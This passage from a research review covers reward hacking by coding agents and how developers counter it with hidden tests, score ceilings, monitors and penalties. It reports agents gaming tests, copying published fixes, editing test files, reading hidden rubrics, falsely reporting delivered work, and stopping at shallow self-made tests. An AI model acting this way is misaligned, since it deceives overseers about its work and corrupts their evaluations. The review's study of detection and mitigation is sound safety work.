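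The researchers then read pairs of attempts at tasks that only the trained model had solved. In one task, the 18th of 20 requirements was that two functions be methods of a particular object. The original model built nearly the whole feature but put those functions elsewhere, and it failed 16 of 137 tests. The trained model made them methods of that object. In another task, the original model tested only the form of function definition that its code already handled, while the trained model started with the example in the specification and then looked for variants that might break its code. Mehta and colleagues link this second change to concealment. An agent that cannot see the tests has no better evidence about its reward than its own tests of the stated requirements, so attempts that test more widely tend to score higher. The trained model did not simply work longer, since its median attempt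 on DeepSWE took 98 steps, down from 150.

This result is encouraging for the commenter's hypothesis, but it doesn't isolate the effect of hiding the tests. Mehta and colleagues compared the trained model with the one they started from, but didn't train a third model that could read the tests. The improvement could therefore have come from the detailed specifications, the partial credit or more practice. They describe hidden tests as common in this kind of training, and think their tasks differ from others in the itemised specifications and the reward rule.

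The tasks also made it hard to tell an agent that serves the user from one that serves the grader. Every stated requirement had at least one check, so an agent that served only the grader, and expected a test for each sentence of the specification, would still do exactly what the user asked. A trainer could separate the two by consistently leaving one kind of requirement, such as documentation, unchecked.

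### Finished agents that can run the tests

The closest direct comparison of hidden and available tests seems to have involved no training. In *Building to the Test*, Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) gave two GitHub Copilot agents, one using Claude Opus 4.7 and the other GPT-5.5, a working data table for web pages and asked them to rebuild it in a different programming framework. The result had to be a library, a set of reusable parts that other programmers could put into their own pages. The researchers scored it with 222 tests that operated the table on a demonstration page, for example by sorting it or resizing a column.

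In six runs, the agents had no access to the tests. Each time they built a real but unfinished library that passed between 148 and 189 tests. In the other twelve runs, they could run the tests and see the name and result of each one, though not its code. The agents ran the tests in eleven of these runs and passed 221 or 222 each time.

In seven of those eleven runs, however, the agent had written at least one major feature directly into the demonstration page, and the library's own version was either missing or unused. When Ma and colleagues disabled the column-resizing code in one such library, the program still passed all 29 resizing tests. Another run produced a single 1,758-line file and no library, yet the agent reported that it had delivered the parts the user wanted.

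The tests could check only the page, so they did not cover the required library, much like the changelog line in the date example. Agents that could run the tests had a precise signal of when to stop, but it did not depend on the library. GPT-5.5 neglected the library even when the prompt described the tests as a development aid and not the goal, whereas Claude did so only under a looser prompt. In the one run where the agent could run the tests but never did, it built a real library and passed 161 tests, much as if the tests had been hidden.

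Ma and colleagues don't call this reward hacking, because the tests were accurate and the agents never saw the test code. The runs without a working library come close to reward hacking under a definition based on what the user intended. The experiment was small, using one task and three runs for each combination of agent and instructions. Still, hiding the tests had a drawback as well as a benefit, because agents without them kept to the form of the request but missed between 33 and 74 of the behaviours that the table needed.

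### Stopping at an easy test

Agents without the official tests still have to decide when they have finished. In the six runs of Ma and colleagues' experiment where the agents could not access those tests, they wrote small tests of their own that never used the table as a user would. In one run, Claude considered testing the table in a browser but decided against it because "the unit tests cover the logic".

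In *Early stopping and low-quality delivery in frontier coding agents*, Fu describes gaming observed while training and evaluating large agents. An agent would work out in its chain of thought which tests the evaluation would probably run. It would then write a couple of easy tests of its own and declare the task done as soon as they passed, leaving edge cases uncovered and the real requirement unmet. On office-type tasks, agents similarly guessed the user's rough expectations and, after very few steps, handed over work that barely met them.

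Fu distinguishes this from reward hacking because the agent exploits no loophole. It doesn't alter the tests or copy expected values into its code, so a monitor looking for such tricks would find nothing. Fu uses an extreme example from DeepMind's MONA project to show how weak a self-made test can be. The agent first writes a test that an empty list should produce an empty list, then a program that returns an empty list whatever the input.

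This is the opposite of what Mehta and colleagues saw, since both groups of agents wrote their own tests but only one used them to look for mistakes. But Fu gives no measured rates and does not describe the graders in enough detail to explain the difference. Fu reports that the problem tends to get worse in larger and more capable models, and that forcing the agent to keep working or giving it better examples to imitate can help a lot. Fu says the cause is still unclear.

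In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) gave ten agents chains of 20 successive requests on real software projects, 280 chains in all. Hidden tests graded the code after each request, but the agents never learned the results and moved on to the next request regardless. Depending on the model, agents completed between 66% and 84% of individual requests. On average, only 51% of chains ended with every hidden test passing. The agents declared a request finished when their own tests passed, but passing those tests barely lowered the chance of a mistake.

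An agent could stop early because it sincerely believes it has finished, even if it hasn't guessed that the grader is lenient. When Cuadron and Gupta showed models a finished program and asked whether it was correct, the models were right only 53% of the time.

Their next experiment suggests that the agents could nevertheless have done some of the missing work. After a failed request, the researchers told the agent only that verification had failed and let it try once more. Agents repaired between a tenth and a third of their failures. The message contained no clue about what went wrong, so in those cases the agent could have found the mistake by looking harder. When the researchers also named the failing test, agents repaired between a quarter and a half. Many failures remained even then, which points to a lack of skill.

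Hidden tests give similar feedback during training, but it reaches the model as a weight update after the attempt has ended. A low reward discourages stopping early only if the hidden tests are more thorough than the agent's own and another attempt in the group scored higher. If the hidden tests are as shallow as Fu's agents expected, an agent that stops early has correctly predicted what the grader rewards, and training will reinforce stopping early.

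### A ceiling on honest scores

Randomness can also help a developer catch agents that have obtained the answers. Lodkaew, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Deceive Us?*, propose CapCode, a framework for building coding datasets with randomised tests. The tests are deliberately designed so that the best score an agent can expect without cheating is below 100%. A score well above that ceiling is evidence of cheating.

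An invented dataset of 100 tasks shows how this can work. For 80 of them, the correct output is fixed. For the other 20, the specification allows two equally good outputs, such as either of two shortest routes on a map, and the test writer tosses a coin to choose which one the test accepts, so skill doesn't help an agent predict it. A perfect honest agent passes all 80 ordinary tasks and about half of the others, so the highest score an honest agent can expect is 90.

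Scores vary a little by chance. The perfect agent gets 92 or more about a quarter of the time, so a score of 92 doesn't show that an agent has seen any of the expected outputs. The perfect agent gets 97 or more only about once in 780 attempts at the whole dataset, and 100 about once in a million, so an agent that scores 97 has almost certainly seen some of them.

A score below the ceiling isn't evidence of honesty, because a weaker agent could solve 50 tasks itself, copy the answers to 30 others, and score 80, which wouldn't look suspicious.

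CapReward applies the same principle to training by discouraging the model from pushing its score past the ceiling. In the invented dataset, one rule with this effect would give the agent its score up to 90 and deduct a point for every point above that. Copying every answer would then earn 80, less than the perfect honest agent's average of about 88. That average is below 90 because lucky and unlucky coin tosses both slightly reduce the agent's reward.

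Partial copying could still earn more reward than honest work. An agent that had all the answers and deliberately got ten wrong would earn exactly 90 every time, slightly more than the honest agent. Any rule that gives the highest reward for a score at the ceiling has this weakness, although the agent would have to know where the ceiling was to exploit it. An agent that can honestly solve only 60 tasks would earn far more by copying its way up to the ceiling than by working honestly.

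In experiments on several datasets, Lodkaew and colleagues found that CapCode detected cheating while preserving the ranking of models by performance. Training with CapReward reduced cheating and produced models that followed the task specifications more closely. Unlike the results for finished agents, this finding concerns what a model learns from its reward. But the method targets agents that obtain answers they shouldn't have, so it would not flag an agent that guesses which behaviours the tests cover and neglects the rest. For example, the one-line program that rejects only 31 February would score below the ceiling because it has no information about the coin tosses.

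### Changing the checks as the agent improves

A grader that is hard to guess at the start of training may not stay that way. In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen Team argues that no fixed reward function can stay effective as a model improves. Nobody can measure a user's intent directly, so every test or rubric is an approximation. Training rewards the model for satisfying the approximation, and a more capable model finds more places where the approximation differs from the intent. The team concludes that developers must keep rebuilding their checks as the model changes.

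One of its experiments suggests that a complex rubric is not enough to prevent gaming. The team trained models to build web pages, using language models as judges. Some judges scored fixed inputs, such as screenshots and source code, with checklists that averaged about 26 items per task in one evaluation. During reinforcement learning, the models learned to write increasingly long code, which raised their scores. The judges' bias towards length mattered more than the number of criteria, and a model could learn to exploit that bias through repeated training without working out the whole rubric.

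The team replaced these judges with one that scores the page in use. A program clicks, scrolls and fills in forms in a real browser, and the judge examines the recordings. Models trained against this judge kept a stable output length and did better on test tasks. Extra code that changes nothing for the visitor no longer raised the score, so the improvement came from observing something closer to what users care about.

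For software projects, the team kept the tests but added a monitor that changes during training. The monitor checks a log of each attempt, including the commands the agent ran and the files it opened, and reduces the reward when it detects a suspicious pattern. After each stretch of training, a reviewing agent searches new attempts, particularly those that passed the tests or triggered the monitor, for shortcuts the monitor doesn't yet detect. The team adds the recurring ones to the monitor's list of suspicious patterns.

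The table gives the averages across three benchmarks for models trained with and without the monitor. The bottom row is the sum of the other two.

| Result | Without the monitor | With the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the tests, no suspicious pattern | 40.2% | 60.5% |
| Passed the tests, suspicious pattern | 28.6% | 0.6% |
| Passed the tests in total | 68.8% | 61.1% |

These figures depend on the monitor that the model trained against, so a shortcut that the monitor can't recognise counts as clean work. The total in the last row fell by almost eight points. This suggests that the model gave up some of its shortcuts, because a model that had only learned to disguise them would probably have passed as many tests as before. The comparison doesn't show how much the updates contributed, because the alternative was no monitor at all.

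Changing the checks also limits what a model can learn from repetition. In the ten-requirement example, a thousand attempts were enough to reveal which requirements the developer favoured. If the developer changes the favourites before then, the pattern is out of date by the time the model has learned it. But a model that pursues reward flexibly may adapt to each change, so the developer has to keep finding the new shortcuts before training has reinforced them for long.

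### When uncertainty favours the user's intent

Whether hidden tests follow from the agent's instructions matters more than whether they are secret. The Qwen Team found training tasks whose tests checked features unrelated to the written request, and others whose tests required a typo in the output. A complete, honest solution fails these tests, and an agent can pass them only by guessing the grader's quirks or finding a leak. When the team used another model to filter out tasks with unclear instructions or badly matched tests, training gave better results on two of three benchmarks and similar results on the third.

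Such tasks can reverse the incentive, as the inequality at the start of this section shows. Suppose that complete work passes 90% of the time, a narrow guess passes 60% of the time, and effort carries no penalty. Training then strongly favours complete work. But if the hidden tests in 40% of tasks also check for something missing from the specification, complete work fails those tasks and passes only 54% of the time overall. If the guesser can anticipate the extra requirements and keep its pass rate at 60%, training will favour guessing, even though the tests have become harder for an honest reader of the specification to predict.

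Uncertainty about the grader is most likely to lead an agent to do what the user intended when the hidden checks cover the whole specification and don't go beyond it. The agent must also be skilled enough to complete the task in at least some attempts, or training has no real solutions to reinforce. Mehta and colleagues' tasks seem to have met both conditions. On the longest SpecBench programs, some agents passed almost none of the held-out tests, so a training run might never produce a real solution.

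Training favours doing the minimum that seems likely to pass when checks are shallow or follow a pattern, and when extra work is penalised. It also does so when the agent can't tell complete work from incomplete work, because even an agent that wants to be thorough will then stop too soon. Fu's agents may have faced any of these conditions.

The second part of the commenter's hypothesis, realistic prompts, has been tested less. The Qwen Team came close to testing it by using real users as graders. A language model processed engineers' conversations with a coding assistant and labelled each of the engineers' replies as approval, rejection or neither. Excluding the opening requests, about 20% of the replies were negative and only 3.5% were positive. The team trained directly on the labelled conversations rather than building a separate reward model from the labels, because it expected a stronger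 agent to exploit such a model. Performance improved on five internal benchmarks.

A model trained on recorded conversations can't experiment on the grader, so it has one fewer way to discover what earns undeserved approval. But the engineers in those conversations could object only to faults they noticed, so a model could still learn from their replies that a fault has no consequences if it stays hidden until after the conversation ends.

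## Agents that search for the hidden answer or grader

None of the three responses to the date-checking task involves looking for the hidden tests. But an agent with a command line and internet access could search for the tests, the scoring criteria or a finished solution. It might find a later version of the booking project and copy its `is_valid` function. The copy would probably be correct, so neither the reward nor a held-out score would show where it came from.

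During its capabilities training, o3 increasingly searched for a grader it assumed was there, but most published counts are of agents searching for solutions. Many coding benchmarks use bugs that public projects fixed long ago, so the fixes are often online. The original fix is also the safest thing to submit, because the benchmark's builders normally check that it passes the hidden tests.

### Published fixes on SWE-bench Pro

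*Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, by Naman Jain, reports an audit by Cursor, a company that sells AI coding tools. Another model read the logs of 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8, at its maximum effort setting, without seeing which had passed. In 57% of the attempts, Opus found the published fix on the web and reproduced it almost word for word. In 9%, it took the fix from the project history stored with the task. Of the attempts that passed, 63% had retrieved the answer.

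Cursor then removed the history, blocked almost all internet access and ran the benchmark again. Opus's score fell 14 points, from 87.1% to 73.0%. If 63% of its original passes came from retrieval, it had passed about 55% of all tasks that way. If its other results stayed the same, it could have solved about three-quarters of those tasks without the published fix. Lack of skill therefore doesn't explain most of the searching, though the agent may not have known in advance which tasks it could solve.

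Cursor has a commercial interest in these results because it promotes its own benchmark, built from private code, as an alternative. But its own model, Composer 2.5, had the largest drop on SWE-bench Pro, from 74.7% to 54.0%. Two technical problems are more serious. Jain gives no error rate for the auditing model, and blocking the internet also stops an agent from reading documentation, so some of the lost points may have come from honest work.

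The drop was larger for newer Claude models. On a multilingual version of the benchmark, it was 0.3 points for Opus 4.6, 4.3 for Opus 4.7 and 9.1 for Opus 4.8, all at maximum effort. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 lost less than 4 points and showed no such increase. Agents also tried to cheat more often when Cursor told them to keep working without stopping.

One agent couldn't reproduce a 2019 bug with the copy of the program on its machine, so it inferred that someone had fixed the bug and searched for the fix. In a few other cases, agents found the hidden tests, and one wrote the expected error message directly into its code.

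### Counting successes and counting attempts

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found far less successful cheating when it searched its own logs in late 2025. o3 solved two of 498 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a related benchmark, by reading a newer version of the code. The other four models solved none that way, although the agents had internet access. Opus 4 sometimes looked at later changes in a project's history, but CAISI found no case in which it viewed the official fix for the task it was working on.

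Most of the difference between CAISI's and Cursor's figures probably comes from the models. CAISI examined systems from 2025, and even Opus 4.6, released later, lost less than a point on either benchmark when Cursor blocked access to the answers. The counting rules also differed. CAISI counted only successful cheating on these tasks and had people confirm each case, while Cursor's auditor labelled retrieval whether or not the attempt passed.

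CAISI's results show more gaming when failed attempts are included. On Cybench, a set of hacking challenges in which the agent has to find a secret string, GPT-5 solved three challenges by finding answers online and o3 solved one that way. In another comparison, all 14 models tried to guess the string on at least one task, and some did so in most of their attempts, but no guess succeeded. On SWE-bench Verified, o4-mini edited the test files on eight tasks, and four other models did so on one or two. These edits didn't affect the scores because CAISI restored the files before grading.

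Other audits of Cybench use different counts. *Every Model Cheats* (2026) cites an audit by Stein, Brown and colleagues, which found that agents had searched for published solutions or overwritten tests in 16 of 464 successful runs (3.4%). The paper's own count also includes failed attempts, and it treats a web search as cheating if the query names the challenge or the competition it came from. Counting only successful runs shows how much cheating inflates a benchmark score, while including failed attempts comes closer to measuring what the agents are inclined to do.

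Even counting an agent's attempts to cheat requires judging what the user would have wanted. CAISI treats looking up a bug's later fix as cheating because a programmer repairing a live bug has no such fix to copy. But a user whose bug someone had already fixed might want the agent to copy that fix.

### Closing a channel during training

An agent that finds the hidden answer or grader during training earns reward as well as an inflated score. In *LEGO-RL*, Du, Jiang and colleagues (2026) describe a system for training coding agents and list the shortcuts they saw while developing it. They measured how often these shortcuts occurred before adding the defences.

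| Shortcut | Incidence before the defences | Defence |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the project's history | 4.6–20.5% | Hide the history until grading |
| Downloading the reference fix | 1.9% | Restrict network access |
| Editing test files | 2.4–19.4% | Withhold the tests until grading and undo any edits to them |

Withholding the tests here blocked tampering, which was only one of three ways an agent could get an undeserved reward. An agent that couldn't touch the tests could still have looked for the answer elsewhere. Du and colleagues caution that their defences cover the failures they observed and may not stop others.

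The table doesn't give matching rates from after the defences were added, so it doesn't show whether agents stopped trying. In one training run with the defences in place, the share of attempts in which the agent reread a file after editing it rose from 73.6% to 98.1%, and the agent came to look at about twice as many files before its first edit. It may have checked its work more because it had no answer to retrieve, but practice alone could have had the same effect.

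Whether training discourages a search that finds nothing depends on what the search costs. Suppose an agent passes a task honestly with probability $q$, and that it can find the answer in a share $\varepsilon$ of training tasks. If it always looks for the answer first and works honestly when it finds nothing, its chance of passing is

$$\varepsilon + (1-\varepsilon)q,$$

which is higher than $q$ by $\varepsilon(1-q)$. If the search costs $c$ in whatever the training penalises, training favours searching whenever $\varepsilon(1-q)$ is greater than $c$.

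Suppose an agent can find the hidden answer in 5% of tasks. If it passes 40% of tasks honestly, searching first raises its pass rate to 43%. On harder tasks, where it passes 5% honestly, searching nearly doubles the rate, to almost 10%. An agent can therefore learn to search even when 19 out of 20 searches find nothing, and searching helps it more on tasks it is less likely to pass honestly.

If the developer closes every channel, $\varepsilon$ is zero and searching brings no reward. Training then weakens the habit if searching uses up time the agent needed for the task, or if the reward includes a penalty for length. But training does not discourage a quick look that leaves the pass rate unchanged and incurs no penalty, so the agent could start cheating again as soon as it worked somewhere with an open channel. A monitor that lowers the reward for the attempt itself, like the one the Qwen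 Team used, would discourage even quick looks, at least those it detects.

### When the scoring criteria are within reach

*CheatBench* (Phan, Yang et al., 2026), a benchmark the Center for AI Safety released in September 2026, tests what finished agents do when hidden material is within reach. It covers ten kinds of work. Most tasks give the agent an assignment that implies independent work, such as a job interview, and plant a clue that leads to an answer or another forbidden aid. Noticing the clue doesn't count as cheating. In most categories, trying to follow it to the forbidden material does, but in some the agent must succeed in reading the material.

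One category is close to concealed grading. In it, the agent draws a picture for a competition, and the prompt says the standings depend on a held-out rubric. A file in the workspace reveals where the rubric is. Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and Muse Spark 1.3 never read the rubric. GPT-6 Sol read it in 40% of runs, Claude Fable 5.1 in 90%, and DeepSeek V4 Pro, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.7 in every run. The samples were small, with at most ten runs for some models and 20 for others.

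Every valid drawing in this competition ranked sixth, behind five invented opponents, however many times the agent revised it. Honest work cannot succeed in several other tasks either. In one, the checker accepts only a planted number and rejects the true count of jigsaw pieces. Phan and colleagues wanted to see what agents do when honest work is difficult, so their cheating rates probably overstate how often the same agents cheat on tasks they can complete.

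In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR judged the following month that the break-in seemed aimed mainly at learning how the scorer worked. That finding does not establish whether hiding the scoring contributed to the break-in, which would depend on what the agents already knew about the scoring.

### Two rates for the same model

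Gray Swan, an AI security company, launched its Frontier Hazard Tracker in December 2026. It compares models on 17 benchmarks, one of which measures reward hacking in 25 scenarios. Three models have published rates from both CheatBench and the tracker. The tracker's rates are as reported by Fakti, a Bulgarian news site.

| Model | CheatBench | Frontier Hazard Tracker |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 11% | 4.1% |
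| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 75% | 62.8% |
| Grok 4.7 | 78% | 50.9% |

Opus 5.5 scored far below the other two models on both tests, which suggests that the models really differ. The scores are harder to compare across tests. CheatBench weights ten categories equally, including one that measures how far a model shifts its forecasts towards the user's views, and it counts many failed attempts. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* describes the tracker's measure as exploiting loopholes to score well without genuinely completing the task. If Gray Swan counts only exploits that work, that alone would lower its rates.

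Small changes in the set-up can change these rates a lot. In a separate chess experiment, Phan and colleagues changed one sentence of the prompt to be about the agent's ability against "other players" instead of the best chess programs, and GPT-6 Astra's cheating rate fell from 90% to 15%. Muse Spark 1.3 cheated in 42% of cases with its own company's harness and in 97% with a general-purpose one.

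The tracker's lowest rate was 0.8%, for GPT-6.2 Astra, while the earlier GPT-6 Astra scored 47% on CheatBench. Differences in prompt wording, rather than improvement between versions, could account for much of this gap. When Phan and colleagues added "Solve the problem yourself and submit your own work" to their prompts, GPT-6 Astra's score fell to 4.2%.

### Motives behind a low rate

Phan and colleagues say a low score shows only that an agent did not take the opportunities they had planned. It may not have found them. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro cheated less than recent models partly because they found fewer of the planted clues, though they also acted on fewer of those they found. An agent's cheating rate can also vary greatly between kinds of work. Opus 5.5 had the lowest overall score and never cheated in five of the nine categories that count cheating directly, but it opened a planted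 proof in 62% of the mathematics runs.

The reminder's effect also has several possible explanations. GPT-6 Astra may have wanted to respect the user's wishes but not realised that the material was off limits. It may follow any explicit instruction closely, whatever it would do without one. Or it may have taken the reminder as a sign that someone would check its work for cheating and mark it down. Any of these would produce the fall from 47% to 4.2%. Mantas Mazeika, one of the benchmark's authors, leans towards the second explanation. He told IT Brew that developers have made models "extremely rabid instruction followers" (*This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*). The reminder did not work on Gemini 3.8 Flash, which scored slightly higher with it, at 80%, than without it.

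In CheatBench, agents cheated in 74.6% of the runs in which they wrote that the task might be testing their honesty, and in 62.3% of the rest. This doesn't show that suspicion encourages cheating, because an agent is more likely to suspect bait once it has found some, and only an agent that has found the bait can take it. The comparison also covers only suspicions that agents wrote down, so it can't rule out that some agents held back because they suspected a test.

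Models' statements about their own conduct don't settle the matter either. In one run, Claude Opus 5 wrote that using a colleague's protein designs would misrepresent its abilities and that it shouldn't look at them, then opened the file in its next action. In cybersecurity tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, all five models took shortcuts that the rules banned. When asked afterwards, they called this wrong less than half the time, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. A model that denies wrongdoing may sincerely read the rules differently, or it may be giving the answer it expects to be best received.

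A developer could learn more by varying what the agent can gain from the search. In the drawing competition, for example, the developer could tell one group of agents that the final mark depends on the rubric and another that the mark is already fixed, while making the rubric equally easy for both groups to find. An agent that wants a higher mark has a reason to read the rubric only if it is in the first group. If both groups read it equally often, curiosity or a habit of opening every file would be a better explanation than wanting a higher mark.

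## Rewarding only honest solutions: the perfect-labels and Qwen3-4B experiments

If a developer could recognise every hack, training could reward only honest solutions, whether or not the agent could see the tests. In at least one experiment, such training produced a dishonest model, even though it seems natural to expect an honest one.

### Honest answers to a prompt that asked for hacks

In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner (2025) gave GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, short programming problems with their test cases. One test in each problem was wrong, so a program could pass them all only by treating that test's input as a special case.

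The researchers first used a system prompt, a standing instruction that comes before the task, to tell the model that it had to pass the tests to get any reward, even if that meant special-casing the incorrect ones. With that prompt, 28% of the model's answers were hacks. The researchers then sampled ten answers to each problem, kept one honest answer and dropped any problem that had none. Another model judged which answers were hacks, and Azarbal read many of the answers herself and removed two or three hacks that the judge had missed. The researchers then deleted the system prompt and fine-tuned the model on the problems alone, paired with the 146 remaining answers and the reasoning that led to them.

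Afterwards, the model hacked significantly more often on new problems of the same kind, nearly as often as a model trained in the ordinary way only on hacks. A reader objected that this comparison was misleading because the ordinary training kept the system prompt, and a model trained that way may learn to hack only when told to. In a more informative comparison, the researchers trained on the same kind of honest answers but left the system prompt in, and hacking fell. The honest answers therefore raised hacking only when the researchers removed the system prompt used to generate them before training.

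### What the reasoning carried

Half of the reasoning in the training data mentioned a test case, 32% stated an intention to pass the tests, and 20% pointed out that a test was wrong. On one problem, the model had to find the smallest of three numbers, and a test wrongly gave 20 as the answer for 10, 20 and 0. The model considered adding a condition to work around the error, then wrote a correct one-line function. The code alone would get full marks, but fine-tuning on the reasoning along with the code also teaches the model to consider workarounds, and it may use one on another problem.

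Most of the reasoning was milder than this. When a reader asked for a random sample, Azarbal judged seven of ten answers innocent, one borderline and two suspicious.

The answers might also have passed on the tendency through subliminal learning, in which a model trained on another model's output picks up traits that the text does not openly express, usually because the two models share a starting point. To check for this, Azarbal and colleagues trained other OpenAI models on GPT-4o-mini's answers. GPT-4o hacked more afterwards, while GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had already hacked often, hacked less. Every model still hacked more than it did when trained with the system prompt left in, so subliminal learning can't be the whole explanation. The drops in the two GPT-4.1 models also suggest that the effect is limited, because a model that already thinks about hacking has less to learn from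 the reasoning and more to learn from the honest code at the end.

Several readers asked for an experiment that trained on the code without the reasoning. If hacking didn't rise, the reasoning would be the likely cause. Azarbal agreed it would be valuable. Another reader suspected the filter, because problems that invite hacking leave few honest answers, and the surviving ones may come from problems where the model talked about cheating but had no natural way to do it. He expected that keeping one answer per problem would at least halve the effect on other models. The researchers had already selected answers that way. A third objection was that the judge might have let hacks through. Besides the manual check, the researchers had first seen the effect in a multiple-choice version, where the model picked one of two programs and no judge was needed.

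### From imitation to reinforcement

As in the date example, an agent that guesses at hidden tests and then writes a correct program earns full reward. The perfect-labels result suggests that reinforcing such an attempt could make the agent more likely to hack elsewhere, even if the grader is accurate and hidden.

However, Azarbal and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate chosen text, and imitation can introduce a habit more easily than reinforcement learning can. Let $q$ be the share of attempts in which the model reasons about the tests. Imitation pulls $q$ towards its share in the training text, whether or not the reasoning does any good. In reinforcement learning, the model usually produces its own attempts under the same prompt it trains on, and the update depends on how well they score. If $p_T$ is the chance of passing with such reasoning and $p_N$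 the chance without it, the overall pass rate is $qp_T + (1-q)p_N$. Increasing the log odds of the reasoning, $\ln\frac{q}{1-q}$, by a small amount changes that pass rate in proportion to

$$q(1-q)(p_T - p_N).$$

In this simplified model, reinforcement learning strengthens the reasoning only if it helps the agent pass, for example by guessing that there is a leap-year test. The growth of such reasoning during o3's training is consistent with this but doesn't prove it. Azarbal and colleagues say that the prompt change in their experiment is almost certainly not why today's leading models hack.

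A follow-up, *Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming Without Modifying the Specification* (Azarbal, Gillioz and colleagues, 2025), reversed the prompts by generating answers under prompts that discouraged misbehaviour and training on them under more permissive ones. Most of its experiments used fine-tuning, but one used GRPO with a reward that favoured lies missed by a lie detector, which caught 70% of lies. The model became less deceptive than one trained normally, so a difference between the generation and training prompts can matter in reinforcement learning too.

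The same experiment is a reason for caution about the perfect-labels result, because a nearly accurate reward did improve the model's behaviour. When the detector caught 95% of lies, ordinary training cut deceptive replies from 11.2% to 4.4%, slightly better than the 6.0% with the changed prompts.

One commenter suggested applying the idea to the environment instead of the prompt. The model would solve tasks where it could not hack the grader. The developer would then add an opportunity to hack and train the model to submit the same honest solution. For a coding agent, this could mean hiding the tests during the attempt and revealing them during the update. This method would train the model on what to do when it can see the tests, which concealment alone never does. It is only a proposal, and the commenter pointed out that the old solution may make little sense in the altered environment.

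### Penalising hacks or discarding them

Developers who train models with reinforcement learning rarely have perfect labels, so they rely on monitors that make mistakes. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) studied this problem in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, using Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, in a coding environment developed from a benchmark released in December 2025.

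In the December benchmark, the model solved medium and hard problems from LeetCode, a website for programming practice. The prompt mentioned that a function called `run_tests()` would evaluate the solution, but not that the model could replace this function by defining its own. Before training, the model tried this in 0.09% of its answers. In every training run without a remedy, the model found the loophole within about 80 to 100 steps. The trained models hacked in 79% of evaluation answers, and in another 14% they solved the problem correctly but still overwrote the test function.

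The two main remedies were a penalty, which subtracted as much reward as a correct solution earned, and screening, which removed flagged attempts from the update so that the model learned nothing from them directly. Each combination of remedy and monitor had three runs with different random seeds. The probe in the table is a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations, and the judge is another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5.

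| Monitor | With a penalty | With screening |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect labels | About 0% hacking | 0.9% hacking |
| Probe | 0% hacking | Hacking took hold in one of three runs |
| Judge | No run above 20% hacking | Hacking took hold in two of three runs |

With perfect labels, screening and the penalty both produced models that coded better than those trained in an environment without the loophole, which surprised the researchers. Models trained with imperfect monitors lost some of that skill. With equally accurate monitors, models trained with screening solved about 2.3 percentage points more of the problems than those trained with a penalty, probably because screening only discards good code that is wrongly flagged, while a penalty punishes the model for writing it. Inoculation prompting, which needs no monitor, gave modest protection that varied widely between runs.

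The 0.9% in the top row is small, but it would be zero if rewarding only honest results were enough. Hacking slowly rose even though no hack contributed to any update. The labels counted an answer as a hack only if it failed the real tests, so a correct solution that also overwrote `run_tests()` stayed in the training data with full reward, and overwriting became more common. This resembles the perfect-labels result, but here the training was reinforcement learning and the prompt never changed. The model wrote no separate reasoning, so it must have learned the habit from the code itself. The penalty largely avoided the problem because it discouraged overwriting whenever the solution was wrong.

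In *HACKTRACE*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that a monitor should learn to recognise attempts to cheat whether or not they succeed. When an agent could edit the tests, most monitors trained only on successful cheating did worse than chance at telling attempts to cheat from honest work.

### How large a penalty has to be

An accurate monitor can still leave hacking profitable. In the December benchmark, a correct solution earned 3 points and properly formatted code earned another 0.5. Suppose a monitor catches 90% of hacks and the penalty is 3. A hack that the monitor catches keeps 0.5 and one that it misses keeps 3.5, so the average is

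$$0.9 \times 0.5 + 0.1 \times 3.5 = 0.8.$$

An honest solution that fails earns only 0.5. In one of three runs with a simulated monitor of this accuracy, the model started hacking, and the average hacking rate across the three was 15%. Raising the penalty to 4 would lower the average reward for a hack to −0.1, but it would also increase the penalty for honest code that the monitor flagged by mistake.

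Whether hacking or an honest attempt gets a higher average reward depends on how likely the model is to succeed honestly. If $p$ is that chance and the monitor wrongly penalises 10% of honest attempts, the average reward for an honest attempt is $0.2 + 3p$. Hacking then gets a higher average reward on problems where $p$ is below 20%. The untrained model solved the training problems roughly 20% of the time. This may help explain why Wong and colleagues found that adding easier problems reduced hacking.

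Jiang and colleagues measured the effect of penalty size directly. They trained Qwen3-8B on programming-contest problems. The reward was 1 for passing the visible tests, minus a weight times the monitor's score, which ranged from 0 to 1. The table shows results on held-out problems for one set-up.

| Penalty weight | Share of passing solutions that cheated | Honest passes, as a share of all attempts |
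|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 81.6% | 8.2% |
| 0.5 | 81.3% | 9.5% |
| 1 | 29.8% | 23.1% |
| 10 | 2.7% | 27.4% |

At a penalty weight of 0.5, a cheating solution that the monitor caught still scored better than an honest failure, so the penalty had almost no effect. Strong penalties removed most of the cheating, even though the prompt told the agent to pass the tests by any means necessary. Across the main comparisons, however, only 16–17% of attempts under strong penalties passed honestly and also passed the hidden tests, compared with 3–6% without a penalty. Many honest solutions were still wrong because the agent lacked the skill to solve the problems.

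### Longer training against imperfect monitors

The probe that stopped all hacking in December looks less effective after more runs. Wong and colleagues repeated each experiment ten times and trained for 400 steps in the coding environment instead of 200. Most runs with a simple penalty from a probe or a judge still ended in hacking. The models trained with a judge coded only slightly better than before training, and those trained with a probe coded slightly worse.

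More seeds and longer training don't explain the whole difference. The December probe was trained on examples of the loophole it was meant to catch, while the later one was trained on other kinds of data. When Wong and colleagues trained a probe on hacks from three of their own runs, it again suppressed hacking. The December result therefore seems to hold for a monitor trained on examples of the hack, which a developer may not have when a new hack appears.

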